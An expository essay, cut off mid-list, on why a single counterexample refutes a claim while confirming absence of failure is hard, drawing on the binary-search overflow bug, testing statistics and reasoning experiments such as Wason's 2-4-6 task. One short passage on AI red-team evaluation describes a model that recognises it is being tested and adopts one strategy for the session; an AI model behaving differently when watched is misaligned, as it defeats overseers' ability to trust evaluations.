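# Why people are poor at confirming that nothing will fail and better at finding a counterexample

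## What is the difference between finding a failure and showing that there is none?

A counterexample is a single case in which a general claim is false. One counterexample refutes the claim that a system never does X, but to establish that claim, someone has to examine every case or find a proof that covers them all. Karl Popper built his account of science on this asymmetry. Software engineers face it whenever they test a program, and so do people deciding whether an AI system may go ahead. Since the 1960s, psychologists have asked whether people are also better at refuting claims than at confirming them. Understanding their experiments requires some logic and statistics, which a program of about fifteen lines is enough to introduce.

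The program performs binary search, which is roughly how people look up a name in a printed telephone directory. They open it in the middle, discard the half that cannot contain the name, and repeat with the other half. The computer scientist Jon Bentley proved a version correct and tested it in his book *Programming Pearls* (1986). Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's program contained a bug. Bloch's own version, part of the standard Java library, had contained the same bug for about nine years before the bug broke a user's program.

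The fault is in the line that finds the middle of the list by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum. Java stores these positions in a format that cannot hold a number above 2,147,483,647, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number. In a search for the last entry in a list of 1.5 billion, the first round halves the list correctly. The second round adds 750,000,000 to 1,499,999,999 (counting starts at zero), which exceeds the limit and gives a middle position of minus 1,022,483,648. The program crashes because no list has an entry at a negative position.

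### One case against all cases

Programmers overlooked this case for twenty years, yet anyone can check it in a minute with one addition, so a failure that is hard to find can still be easy to check. It doesn't matter who found the case, or whether by skill or luck, because others can run it again and watch the program crash. Someone who reports having looked and found nothing has no such case to share, so others can assess the report only by assessing the search behind it.

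Showing that a program can fail takes only one input on which it fails, while showing that it cannot fail means showing that it succeeds on every input. The second kind of claim, that no failing case exists within a stated range of cases, is an absence claim. Readers of a quiz on binary search in Communications of the ACM had to do both. The earlier versions of the program were all faulty, and one failing case was enough to show that for each. For the last version, readers instead had to argue that it was correct.

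Whether a claim is true can depend on the range it states. Bloch remarks that a list of a billion entries was inconceivable in the 1980s, so "never fails on any list that fits in a present-day machine" may well have been true of Bentley's program when he wrote it, even though "never fails" was false from the start. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) asks for explicit claims because no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions.

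In *Notes on Structured Programming*, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1970) wrote that program testing can serve "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence". He based this conclusion on a machine at his university with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers. The circuit had 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, about 18 quadrillion. At some tens of microseconds each, he calculated, running them all would take more than 10,000 years. Any feasible test therefore covers a negligible fraction of the cases and may miss whole classes of critical ones.

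The word "never" is too strong if taken literally. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, an essay on the remark, points out that if a function has a small, finite set of inputs, a tester can try them all, and the complete test is then a proof. The multiplier shows how soon testing every input becomes impractical. When a claim that a system has no bugs depends on the same claim about each of its parts, having more parts also makes the claim less likely to be true. As a rough rule, Dijkstra multiplied the chances that each part is correct. If each of 1,000 components has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are is about 37%.

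### What a fruitless search is worth

Most searches cover only some of the cases. If such a search finds no failure, that is evidence that there is none. How strong this evidence is depends on how good the search was at finding failures, and can be worked out with a short calculation.

A miss is a fault that the searcher does not report. A false alarm is a report of a fault that does not exist. The detection rate *d* is the share of faults that a given search finds, so the search misses a share of 1 − *d*. Prevalence is the share of inspected cases that contain a fault. When someone draws a case at random from a pool, the probability *p* that it contains a fault, before anyone has looked, equals the prevalence in the pool.

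Suppose the search raises no false alarms. It can then come back empty in two ways. Either there is no fault, with probability 1 − *p*, or there is one and the search misses it, with probability *p*(1 − *d*). The two add up to 1 − *pd*. The probability that a fault is present although the search found nothing is the second route's share of that total:

*p*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *pd*)

If the prior probability of a failure is 20% and a search has a 0.1 chance of detecting it, finding nothing lowers the probability only to 0.18/0.98, or about 18%. With a detection rate of 0.9, it falls to 0.02/0.82, or about 2.4%.

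| Detection rate | Fault probability after finding nothing, if 20% before | If 1% before |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18.4% | 0.90% |
| 0.5 | 11.1% | 0.50% |
| 0.9 | 2.4% | 0.10% |
| 0.99 | 0.25% | 0.01% |

A poor search of a system that was probably sound leaves less risk (0.90%) than a good search of a doubtful one (2.4%). Someone who sees only the final figure cannot tell how much the search lowered the risk.

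Searchers usually get *d* wrong because they have to estimate it. After Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in June 2009, two ships listened for 31 days for the acoustic beacons on its two flight recorders and heard nothing. In *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014) describe how they later estimated the chance that the ships would have heard at least one beacon if they had passed within range. They put the chance of the sensors detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres at 0.9, and the chance of each beacon surviving the crash at 0.8. If the beacons' chances of survival were independent, the chance of hearing at least one was 0.92. If the beacons either both survived or both failed, it was 0.72. The analysts thought the second case more likely and settled on 0.77.

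The wreck lay inside the area the ships had covered. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal. Apparently neither beacon had ever sounded, so the true detection rate was zero. For a patch of sea with a 20% prior probability, the formula with *d* = 0.77 gives about 5%, but the correct figure was still 20%. Stone and colleagues had doubted the beacons and drew a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck lay in a high-probability part of that map, and the 2011 search found it within a week. Welsh (2014) observes in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* that the searchers would not have found the wreck if they had treated the covered area as ruled out.

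The same analysts were more cautious about an earlier failure to find anything. Aircraft had searched the surface for almost six days before spotting any debris, which seemed unlikely if the search had been working as described. The analysts therefore put a probability of 0.7 on the search having been ineffective for reasons unknown to them, which reduces a nominal detection rate of 0.9 to 0.27. When a long search finds nothing, that can be evidence that the search doesn't work as well as evidence that there is no fault.

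An apparent failure can be a false alarm, so it becomes a counterexample only once somebody has checked it. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) describes the case of Smith's newborn daughter, the first child to test positive in a screening programme for rare metabolic disorders after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder had an estimated prevalence of 1 in 250,000. If the test never gave false alarms, she certainly had it. But even with the paper's estimated false-alarm rate of 1 in 14,000, the probability was only about 5%. The crash in binary search is decisive because it is so easy to check.

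### How many clean trials bound a failure rate?

The formula above applies to a fault that is either present or absent, but it is often more useful to know how frequently a system fails in use. If each trial fails with probability *r*, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. The upper 95% confidence bound on *r* is the value that makes this chance 5%. Setting (1 − *r*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *r*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *r*) is close to −*r* when *r* is small, the bound is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this result the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

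Three hundred trials without a failure thus put the bound near 1%, and lowering it to one in a million takes about three million. The bound is the highest failure rate that remains reasonably compatible with the record, and the true rate may be far lower or zero. Even with no failures, the bound can be uncomfortably high. In an example that Winkler and colleagues take from the medical literature, doctors give a new contrast agent to 167 patients and none has a serious reaction. The bound is 1.8%, twelve times the known risk of the old agent. It would take 2,000 patients without a serious reaction for the data alone to show that the new agent is about as safe as the old one.

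Prior knowledge can reduce the amount of failure-free observation needed. If doctors start out believing that the new agent probably resembles the old one, the same 167 patients bring the 95% bound down to 0.11% in one calculation. But most of that assurance comes from the belief, which someone has to justify. Littlewood and Strigini calculated in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that an observer with no prior belief, after seeing a system run for *t* hours without a failure, should give even odds that it will run for another *t*. A thousand hours without a failure therefore gives very little assurance about the next million.

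Aircraft software has to meet far stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system whose allowed probability of failure is one in a billion on a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single failure would take an average of about 10 billion hours of testing to appear, which is more than a million years with one unit or 114 years with ten thousand. Very rare faults do occur in practice. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of execution.

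Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a language model may behave safely in a small trial and still give dangerous information somewhere among billions of requests. If one request in a million fails, a billion requests will produce about a thousand failures.

O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* lists three conditions for the rule of three: independent events, two possible outcomes and a constant probability. In practice, the trials must also resemble real use, because the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly from one site to another, as Littlewood and Strigini note. The tester must also notice each failure. If the tester notices only half of them, the upper bound is about 6/*n*, so 300 apparently clean trials support a bound of 2% instead of 1%.

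An adversary breaks these conditions by choosing the inputs. Someone who wants to crash the old Java program supplies a list with 1.5 billion entries instead of drawing lists at random from ordinary traffic, and the program fails every time. The risk then depends on whether he can find a failing input, and hardly at all on what share of ordinary inputs fail.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) considers a model that works out that it is being tested and adopts a single strategy for the whole session. A thousand clean answers then provide no more information about its safety than that one choice of strategy.

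Kaur, who works at the security company APIsec, also shows when a clean record is stronger evidence than people usually assume. Suppose a tester runs 520 prompts, the size of a well-known public test set, to judge whether a model gives harmful output on 1% of prompts or on 0.5%. A clean result is about fourteen times as likely under the lower rate. Exactly one harmful output also favours the lower rate, though less strongly, since the tester would expect about five at the higher rate. If the rates are instead one in 100,000 and one in 200,000, a single harmful output is the stronger evidence, because it is twice as likely under the higher rate, while a clean result is almost equally likely under either. One failure always shows that a system *can* fail, but when the failures in question are common, a clean record may be better evidence of how often they occur.

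### What a proof covers

For claims about all cases, Dijkstra proposed reasoning about the program's text instead of only running it and checking the results. For binary search, the argument relies on the statement that if the item is in the list, it lies between the two current ends. This is true at the start, when the ends enclose the whole list. Each round discards only entries that are too small or too large, so the statement stays true. The stretch between the ends keeps shrinking, so the search must stop, either at the item or with nothing left to search. These few lines of reasoning cover sorted lists of every length, which no number of trials could do.

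Computers can do some of this work. In *(Programs), Proofs and Refutations (and Tests and Mutants)*, Groce (2024) applies a model checker to binary search. The model checker turns the program and its specification, the statement of what the program should do, into a set of logical constraints. A solution to the constraints is a counterexample. If there is no solution, the program meets its specification. Groce says that an automated testing tool, by contrast, may run for days on a faulty program without finding the bug. On other programs, the testing tool finds the bug quickly and the model checker runs out of memory.

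Yet Bentley's program failed even though he had a proof. He reasoned that the line in question sets the middle to the average of the two ends, rounded down, which is true in mathematics but not for a computer's whole numbers once the sum grows too large. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish this kind of failure from mistakes in the proof itself. They believe better techniques can greatly reduce those mistakes, but a proof always concerns a formal description of the product and its surroundings, and that description may not match the real thing. Bloch had the same problem when he fixed the bug. In 2008, two years after he published a corrected line for the C language, an engineer at Nokia pointed out that the C standard did not guarantee the result.

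The range of cases a proof covers is also easy to overlook. Groce's set-up for the model checker assumes lists of at most ten entries. The verdict "correct" is right for such lists, and the overflow cannot occur in them.

A program can meet its specification and still be wrong, because the specification may not describe what we want. For example, a sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in ascending order". Careful readers can agree on what a binary search program should do, but a student in Groce's essay, which is written as a classroom dialogue, objects that the specification for an operating system is far more complicated than the small program the students hadn't trusted.

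Groce's partial remedy is to have a tool make small random changes to the program, many of which introduce a fault, and repeat the tests or the proof on each altered version. If a faulty version still passes, the tests or the specification have a gap. If none passes, there may still be gaps that no such change would expose, and Groce grants that Dijkstra's remark applies here too. The student who spots the overflow doubts that the tool would have caught it, because the specification, the tests and the proof all rest on the same assumption about how long a list can be.

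## Do people find one counterexample more easily than they rule all of them out?

Psychologists have tested this most directly by asking people what is possible and what must be true. Most of these experiments grew out of mental model theory, which Philip Johnson-Laird and colleagues developed to explain how people reason. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, Johnson-Laird (2010) explains that people who hear a description imagine a situation that fits it, and may then imagine others. Each imagined situation is a mental model, which stands for all situations that share its main features.

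According to the theory, people judge something possible if it is true in at least one of their models, and necessary if it is true in all of them. So they need only one model to answer "yes, that is possible" or "no, that need not be so", but they must check all of them to answer "no, that is impossible" or "yes, that must be so".

That is hard because people have to keep the models in working memory, which holds only a few things at once. Johnson-Laird says people have trouble with more than three models. He describes a problem with two statements: "Raphael is in Tacoma or else Julia is in Atlanta, but not both" and "Julia is in Atlanta or else Paul is in Philadelphia, but not both". Only two situations fit. Either Julia is in Atlanta and neither man is in the city named for him, or Julia is not in Atlanta and both men are in their named cities. If the statements allow "or both", five situations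 fit. Princeton students drew correct conclusions from about 75% of the "not both" problems and fewer than 30% of the "or both" problems. Among members of the public, the figure fell from just over 20% to under 5%. The most common conclusions fitted just one of the possible situations.

### Routes on a map and players in a game

In *A Model Theory of Modal Reasoning*, Johnson-Laird and Bell (1997) compared all four answers by showing 20 students maps with two or four routes between a pair of landmarks. They sometimes asked whether it was possible to go from the church to the bank via a hotel, and sometimes whether it was necessary. One route past a hotel is enough to answer "yes, it is possible", and one route that avoids hotels is enough to answer "no, it is not necessary". To answer "no, it is not possible" or "yes, it is necessary", the students had to look at every route.

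The students took 5.1 seconds on average to correctly answer "yes, possible" and 10.1 seconds to correctly answer "no, not possible", which means that none of the routes on the map made it possible. For questions about necessity, "no" was faster, at 8.3 seconds against 9.3 for "yes". All 20 students showed this pattern.

The gap is five seconds for possibility and only one for necessity because the students were generally quicker to say "yes" than "no". Averaging over the two kinds of question removes that effect and gives 6.7 seconds for answers that needed one route and 9.7 seconds for answers that needed every route.

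The number of routes made no significant difference to the times. If the students checked routes one by one, four should have taken longer than two. Perhaps they could take in a small map at a glance. Johnson-Laird and Bell also concede that the main result is almost self-evident with maps, because all the routes are on the page. They therefore ran a second experiment in which students had to work out the possibilities themselves.

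In one of its problems, two of four people (Allan, Betsy, Carla and David) play one-on-one basketball. If Allan is in the game, Betsy is in. If Carla is in, David is out. Of the six possible pairs, the first rule excludes Allan with Carla and Allan with David, and the second excludes Carla with David. Betsy is in all three remaining pairs, with Allan, Carla or David. A student needs to find only one of these pairs to see that Betsy *can* be in the game, but has to make sure that no permitted pair leaves her out to see that she *must* be in it.

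A companion problem swaps "in" and "out". Its rules are that if Allan is out, Betsy is out, and if Carla is out, David is in. The permitted pairs are Allan and Carla, Allan and David, and Carla and David. People need only one of these pairs to show that Betsy need not play, but they need all three to show that she cannot.

| Correct answer | Cases needed | Maps: time | Basketball: correct | Basketball: time |
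|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, possible" | one | 5.1 s | 91% | 18.0 s |
| "No, not possible" | all | 10.1 s | 65% | 22.3 s |
| "No, not necessary" | one | 8.3 s | 81% | 22.7 s |
| "Yes, necessary" | all | 9.3 s | 71% | 25.6 s |

Twenty Princeton undergraduates each solved 32 such problems. On average they got 86% right when one pair was enough and 68% when they needed all three. They got 65% right on "not possible", which is poor for a problem with six pairs to consider, since guessing would give 50%. Students varied more than they did with the maps. The accuracy of 14 of the 20 followed the predicted pattern, one showed the opposite and five showed neither.

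One exception is that the students took about as long to answer "no, not possible" as "no, not necessary", although the first should have taken longer. Johnson-Laird and Bell suspect that the students traded accuracy for speed on these questions, which would also help explain the many errors.

### Approval by default

An experiment with geometry problems seems to contradict these results. Hamami, Mumma and Amalric (2021), in *Counterexample search in diagram-based geometric reasoning*, tested 24 adults from the Paris area who had been to university but had not studied mathematics there. In one problem, the premises (the stated facts) are that a point lies on a line and inside a circle. The line must then cross the circle, so the inference that it does is valid. If the point lies outside the circle, the same inference is invalid, because the line may miss the circle. Any line through the point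 that misses the circle is a counterexample.

Participants first drew a figure that fitted the premises. They then noted whether the line crossed the circle in their drawing and decided whether this was necessarily so. Those who answered "no" made a second drawing to illustrate their answer. Half of the 18 problems were valid.

About 92% of the first drawings were correct. After a correct drawing, the participants judged 96.0% of the valid inferences correctly but only 80.1% of the invalid ones. They were thus better at "necessary" than at "not necessary", the opposite of the basketball students. But when they correctly rejected an inference, 96.6% of their second drawings were correct counterexamples.

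Hamami and colleagues had expected the difference in accuracy because they assumed that people look for a counterexample and answer "valid" if they don't find one. A valid inference has no counterexamples, so even a careless search leads to the right answer. Someone who answered "valid" every time without searching would get all the valid problems right and all the invalid ones wrong. The 96.0% accuracy on valid problems is therefore not evidence that people are good at confirming that no counterexample exists. The 80.1% accuracy on invalid problems is a better measure of their searching, because it is roughly the rate at which they detect counterexamples. When they miss one, they wrongly answer "valid".

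Half the problems were valid, so these accuracy rates imply that about 95% of the "invalid" verdicts were right, compared with about 83% of the "valid" ones.

The gap was wider in an experiment by Neth and Johnson-Laird. *The Search for Counterexamples in Human Reasoning* describes how they asked 20 Princeton students to think aloud about eight inferences, five of them invalid. One invalid inference was that if more than half of the visitors speak English, more than half speak French and more than half speak German, then at least one visitor speaks all three. A counterexample is a group of five in which two speak only English and French, two speak only French and German, and one speaks only English and German.

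The students were right in 62 of the 69 cases (90%) where they called an inference invalid. They judged 72% of all 160 cases correctly, so if they gave a verdict every time, they must have been right in only about 53 of the 91 cases (58%) where they called it valid. Neth and Johnson-Laird report that students often called an inference valid because they had looked for a counterexample and not found one.

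In *Communication, Goals, and Counterexamples in Syllogistic Reasoning*, Vargas and Stenning (2020) found a similar gap with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises such as "all the students taking linguistics are taking Arabic". Twenty-two students judged whether a given conclusion followed. They did almost 25 percentage points better on valid syllogisms than on invalid ones, and got fewer than half of the invalid ones right. Vargas and Stenning made the task hard by pairing each invalid syllogism with the wrong conclusion that people most often draw from it. They think people usually treat the premises as a message from a cooperative speaker and try to work out what the speaker means. People who do this have no reason to look for a situation in which the conclusion is false.

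Students in the basketball experiment were wrong on 35% of the "not possible" problems. Approval by default cannot explain these errors, because students who answered "no" whenever they failed to find a permitted pair that included Betsy would have been right on every one of these problems. Some students may have guessed, and others may have thought of a pair that included Betsy without noticing that it broke a rule.

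People do make mistakes of this second kind. In a problem that Johnson-Laird describes, only one of three statements about a hand of cards is true:

- There is a king or an ace, or both.
- There is a queen or an ace, or both.
- There is a jack or a ten, or both.

Ninety-five percent of participants said there could be an ace in the hand. But an ace would make the first two statements true, and only one statement can be true. Johnson-Laird argues that people make this error because they imagine what makes a statement true and neglect what would make the others false. They find an example quickly and don't check it against everything they know. In the geometry experiment, participants could check a counterexample by looking at their drawing. When they correctly rejected a claim, hardly any of the counterexamples they drew were wrong.

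### Near and distant counterexamples

Hamami and colleagues ran two more experiments to learn what makes a counterexample hard to find. French-speaking participants saw a diagram on a screen and had ten seconds to judge whether a conclusion was necessarily true. Each invalid problem had two versions. The same objects lay inside, outside or across one another in both, but the sizes and distances differed.

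One experiment varied the density of counterexamples, which is their share among all the permitted ways of placing an object. For instance, either most or only a few of the lines through a point outside a circle may miss the circle. Participants answered faster when counterexamples were dense, averaging 4.30 seconds compared with 4.69 when they were sparse. Accuracy hardly changed, at 67.6% with dense counterexamples and 64.5% with sparse ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 25 people in the analysis.

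The other experiment, with 33 new participants, varied the distance to the nearest counterexample, meaning how far the line on the screen would have to move or turn before it missed the circle. Participants judged 73.5% of the invalid problems correctly when the nearest counterexample was close and 64.4% when it was far. They took about the same time in both cases.

Hamami and colleagues infer that people mentally slide or turn one object while keeping the others still, and try only positions near the original. If many of these positions are counterexamples, people find one sooner. If the nearest counterexample lies outside the range they try, they miss it and accept the inference.

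The second drawings in the pencil-and-paper experiment also suggest that participants searched locally. Most changes affected only some of the objects, and participants altered objects in the conclusion about twice as often as those that appeared only in the premises. This search is efficient if the counterexample is similar to the first drawing, but it would not have led a programmer in the 1980s to the enormous lists on which Bentley's binary search fails.

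### Do people search at all?

People can produce counterexamples, but they may not usually look for them. In *Counterexamples in sentential reasoning*, Johnson-Laird and Hasson (2003) asked people without training in logic to justify their judgments about inferences built from words like "if" and "or". The participants used counterexamples more often than any other strategy to refute invalid inferences.

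How often participants used counterexamples depended on the kind of error. Suppose the premise is "A or B, or both". The conclusion "neither A nor B" contradicts the premise, so people can reject the conclusion without looking for a counterexample. The conclusion "A and B" is compatible with the premise but does not follow from it, because A might be true without B. According to Johnson-Laird's figures, participants recognised 92% of the contradictory conclusions as invalid but only 74% of the compatible ones. They used counterexamples for 51% of the compatible conclusions and 21% of the contradictory ones.

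The participants used counterexamples most where they were most useful, but even there they used them only about half the time. One participant never mentioned a counterexample and instead said that the premises lacked a necessary piece of information. Participants who used counterexamples more often tended to judge more accurately. Having to write a justification doesn't explain the results, since a group that wrote none performed about equally well.

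Other experiments found less evidence that people search for counterexamples. Newstead, Handley and Buck (1999), in *Falsifying mental models*, asked people which alternative conclusions they had considered while solving syllogisms, or had them draw diagrams of the premises. Some syllogisms fitted only one model, while others fitted several. If people routinely looked for situations that would refute their first conclusion, they should have produced more models for the syllogisms that fitted several. In four experiments they did not, and those who produced more models were no more accurate. A diagram may not record everything a person has considered, but these results make it doubtful that people routinely search for counterexamples.

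Newstead, Thompson and Handley found in *Generating alternatives* that some people never consider more than their first model of a syllogism, while others do. An average detection rate may therefore combine results from people who search and people who hardly search at all.

People are also less likely to keep looking for a counterexample when their first conclusion seems believable. Johnson-Laird describes an experiment in which participants were told that all the Frenchmen in a restaurant are gourmets and some of the gourmets are wine-drinkers. Most concluded that some of the Frenchmen were wine-drinkers. This does not follow, because the wine-drinkers could all be gourmets of other nationalities. When the researchers replaced "wine-drinkers" with "Italians", very few participants concluded that some of the Frenchmen were Italians. The logic is identical, but the absurd conclusion prompted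 them to look for a situation in which it was false. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning* (1992) also concluded, from a series of experiments, that people stop looking for alternatives if their first model supports a believable conclusion.

Neth and Johnson-Laird suggest that people may be more likely to search for a counterexample when they judge a conclusion they are given than when they draw their own. In one task that the psychologist Peter Wason devised in the 1960s, people have to test their own hypotheses.

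The experiments that compare the two kinds of answer were all small, with 20 to 33 participants in each of those by Johnson-Laird and Bell, Hamami and colleagues, and Neth and Johnson-Laird. The problems were small too. A basketball problem has three permitted pairs, few enough to list by hand, whereas Dijkstra's multiplier had 18 quadrillion cases. Between half and five eighths of the inferences in the geometry and think-aloud experiments were invalid, so participants had reason to expect counterexamples. People who inspect X-ray images or luggage, where targets are rare, tend to stop searching sooner.

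How well people do also depends heavily on the material. In the geometry experiment, participants drew a correct counterexample for about 77% of the invalid problems on which their first drawing was correct. With syllogisms, students usually failed to find even one counterexample. Vargas and Stenning asked two further groups of students to construct counterexamples by ticking which courses each of two imaginary students was taking. One group succeeded in 20% of the cases where a counterexample existed and the other in 31%.

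### Rules or probabilities instead of models?

Some psychologists believe that people reason by applying formal rules to sentences, much as a logician writes a proof. If so, people should find it easier, not harder, to judge an inference valid than to judge it invalid. A person needs only one proof to call an inference valid, but has to search for a proof and fail before calling it invalid. Neth and Johnson-Laird point out that the person can never be certain of having tried every possible proof.

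The rule account can explain the accuracy figures in the basketball experiment. If students tried to prove that Betsy was out and answered "possible" when they failed, they would do better when she could play than when she could not, as they did. If they tried to prove that she was in and answered "not necessary" when they failed, they would also do better on "not necessary" than on "necessary". The response times are harder to explain. A failed search for a proof should take longer than a successful one, yet "yes, possible" was the fastest answer, and "not necessary" was faster than "necessary". Johnson-Laird and Bell add that no existing rule theory could handle these inferences, so they had no rival prediction to test.

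The accuracy figures from the geometry experiment count against the rule account. If people approved an inference only after finding a proof, they would make most of their mistakes on valid inferences, by overlooking the proof. The participants made most of theirs on invalid inferences. Their counterexamples are weaker evidence, because they drew them after giving a verdict and may have thought of them only then. But the students who reasoned aloud for Neth and Johnson-Laird produced counterexamples on about 40 of the 69 occasions when they called an inference invalid.

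On another account, people judge how probable the conclusion is, given the premises. If so, they should reject a conclusion more readily when it is false in a larger share of cases. This share, the density of counterexamples, had no reliable effect on accuracy, although an experiment with 25 people could have missed a modest effect. Distance from the nearest counterexample did affect accuracy, and a line can be moved further from it without changing the number of counterexamples. Johnson-Laird raises a different objection, that a purely probabilistic account cannot explain how people without training in logic solve Sudoku puzzles, where each step has to be certain.

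The effect of distance is also hard to explain with mental model theory. According to Hamami and colleagues, its models represent only relations such as "inside" and "to the left of", so two diagrams with the same relations should be equally easy, however far apart their objects are.

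## Why do people seldom test their own ideas with cases that could refute them?

In the experiments on maps, basketball pairs and diagrams, researchers supplied a claim and asked whether it had to be true. Outside the laboratory, people often start from an idea of their own and must decide how to test it. Wason (1960), in *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, gave 29 psychology students a problem of this kind, now called the 2-4-6 task.

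### Three numbers and a rule

Wason told each student that the numbers 2, 4 and 6 fitted a simple rule about the relation between any three numbers. To discover the rule, the students wrote down other sets of three, with a reason for each choice, and he told them each time whether the set fitted. He asked them to use as few sets as they could, and to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. One 19-year-old began like this:

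| Her numbers | Her reason | Do they fit? |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 10, 12 | Two added each time | Yes |
| 14, 16, 18 | Even numbers in order of magnitude | Yes |
| 20, 22, 24 | Same reason | Yes |
| 1, 3, 5 | Two added to the preceding number | Yes |

She then announced that the rule was to start with any number and add two each time. She was wrong, because Wason's rule allowed any three numbers in increasing order.

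Numbers that go up in twos always go up, so she would have heard "yes" however many such sets she tried. To discover her mistake, she needed a set that broke her own rule but still got a "yes", such as 2, 4, 7. The set 6, 4, 2 would not have refuted her rule, because it breaks both her rule and the true one and so gets a "no".

Her fourth set, 1, 3, 5, did refute her earlier idea that the numbers had to be even. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks* warns that when a person tries a set that fits the hypothesis the person has stated, experimenters may see a bias towards confirmation, even though the set may disconfirm a rival hypothesis. But she tried no set that could refute the idea she was left with. Another student began with the same three sets and also moved on to odd numbers, but then tried 1, 2, 3. The "yes" showed him that the numbers need not go up in twos, and five sets later he announced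 the correct rule.

Only six of the 29 students were right the first time they announced a rule. Twenty-two were wrong, and one never announced a rule. Those who were right had tried 8.0 sets on average, and those who were wrong only 3.7. Fifteen of those who were wrong had tried no set that conflicted with any reason they had written down.

Students did not always change how they tested after Wason told them their rule was wrong. In 16 of 31 cases, the next set a student tried still fitted the rejected rule. Three students announced the same rule again in different words. One of them first said that "the central figure is the mean of the two external ones", and then that the third number is the second plus the difference between the first two, which always gives the same third number.

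Critics objected that the task misleads people, because 2, 4, 6 suggests a much narrower rule than the true one. Wason had considered a similar explanation, that students used to number-series puzzles expected only one rule to fit. This might account for the ten students who made one mistake and then gave the correct rule. It hardly accounts for the nine who announced two or more wrong rules, since their first mistake had shown them that a rule could fit all their sets and still be wrong. The request to use few sets may also have led some students to stop testing early.

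The best answer to these objections comes from a later study described in *Peter Wason (1924–2003)*, an obituary by Evans and Johnson-Laird (2003). Wason asked people who had announced a wrong rule how they could find out if they were wrong. Most replied that they would go on producing sets that fitted their rule. That test could not have exposed the mistake, so they were not just saving effort.

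### When can a positive test refute?

Psychologists often cite the 2-4-6 task as an example of confirmation bias. In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) object that researchers have used the term for different things, from discrediting unwelcome evidence to choosing tests that are unlikely to produce such evidence. They describe what the students did as positive testing. If the tester's hypothesis is correct, the case examined in a positive test should have the property in question, and the case examined in a negative test should lack it.

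Someone who runs a positive test may sincerely want to find out if the hypothesis is wrong. Whether the test can reveal this depends on how the hypothesis relates to the truth. The table compares the hypothesis "goes up in twos" with five possible true rules.

| True rule | Compared with the hypothesis | Positive test that refutes it | Negative test that refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing numbers | Broader | None | 2, 4, 7 (fits) |
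| Three even numbers | Overlapping | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | 4, 6, 2 (fits) |
| Consecutive even numbers | Narrower | 1, 3, 5 (does not fit) | None |
| Decreasing numbers | No overlap | Any | 6, 4, 2 (fits) |
| Goes up in twos | Identical | None | None |

The fourth case cannot arise in the 2-4-6 task, because the student knows from the start that 2, 4, 6 fits. Wason deliberately set up the first case, in which positive tests are useless. Negative tests would be just as useless in the third case.

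In practice, people testing a hypothesis usually don't know which case they are in, so Klayman and Ha ask which kind of test is more likely to refute a wrong hypothesis. Suppose 100 of a town's 10,000 inhabitants have a disease, and a doctor's hypothesis about who gets it picks out 100 people, of whom only 60 are ill. The hypothesis wrongly includes 40 healthy people and misses 40 patients.

If the doctor examines someone the hypothesis picks out, she has a 40% chance of finding a counterexample. If she examines one of the other 9,900 people, her chance is 40 in 9,900, or about 0.4%. The positive test is therefore 99 times as likely to refute the hypothesis. More generally, if a share *p* of all cases has the property and the hypothesis picks out the same share, the ratio is (1 − *p*)/*p*, so positive tests are more likely to refute it whenever fewer than half the cases have the property.

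The hypothesis misses 40 of the 100 patients, and the doctor will never find them by examining the people it picks out. The doctor does best to start with people known to be ill and check whether the hypothesis picks them out.

The choice of test also depends on which mistakes matter more. In Klayman and Ha's examples, a personnel director who worries most about hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent. With a serious infectious disease, it is more important to check people who have tested negative, in case some of them are infected.

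In the 2-4-6 task, the usual hypothesis, "goes up in twos", covers far too few cases. There are a million possible sequences of three whole numbers from 1 to 100, with repeats allowed. The numbers increase, as the true rule requires, in 161,700 of them, but they go up in twos in only 96. A student who tried sequences at random would have had about a 16% chance of refuting the hypothesis with each one, and about an 83% chance within ten, while a student who tried only sequences that go up in twos could not have refuted it.

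The claim that a system never fails, if false, errs in the opposite direction by covering too many cases. It predicts success on every input, so every test is a positive test and could in principle refute it. Unlike the students, the programmers who overlooked the fault in binary search were using a kind of test that could refute their claim, but the lists they tried were too short to reveal the fault. Klayman and Ha distinguish two meanings of "seeking disconfirmation": trying cases that the hypothesis predicts will lack the property, and trying the cases most likely to prove the hypothesis wrong. Only the second is possible for a claim that covers every case.

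Klayman and Ha think people fall back on positive testing out of habit, without working any of this out, when a task is demanding or they lack specific knowledge of it. Because the habit often works well, people may never learn when it fails. If this is right, the students didn't notice that their tests could not refute their ideas, but they weren't trying to protect those ideas.

### Four cards on a table

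In the 2-4-6 task, people have to invent their own tests, but Wason's selection task, which he devised a few years later, gives them four to choose from. The experimenter lays out cards showing A, K, 2 and 7, and explains that each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Participants must choose the cards they need to turn over to find out whether this rule is true: every card with a vowel has an even number on its opposite side.

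Only a card with a vowel and an odd number would be a counterexample, so the four cards differ in what they can reveal:

- **A** could have an odd number on the back, which would refute the rule.
- **K** cannot refute the rule, which applies only to vowels.
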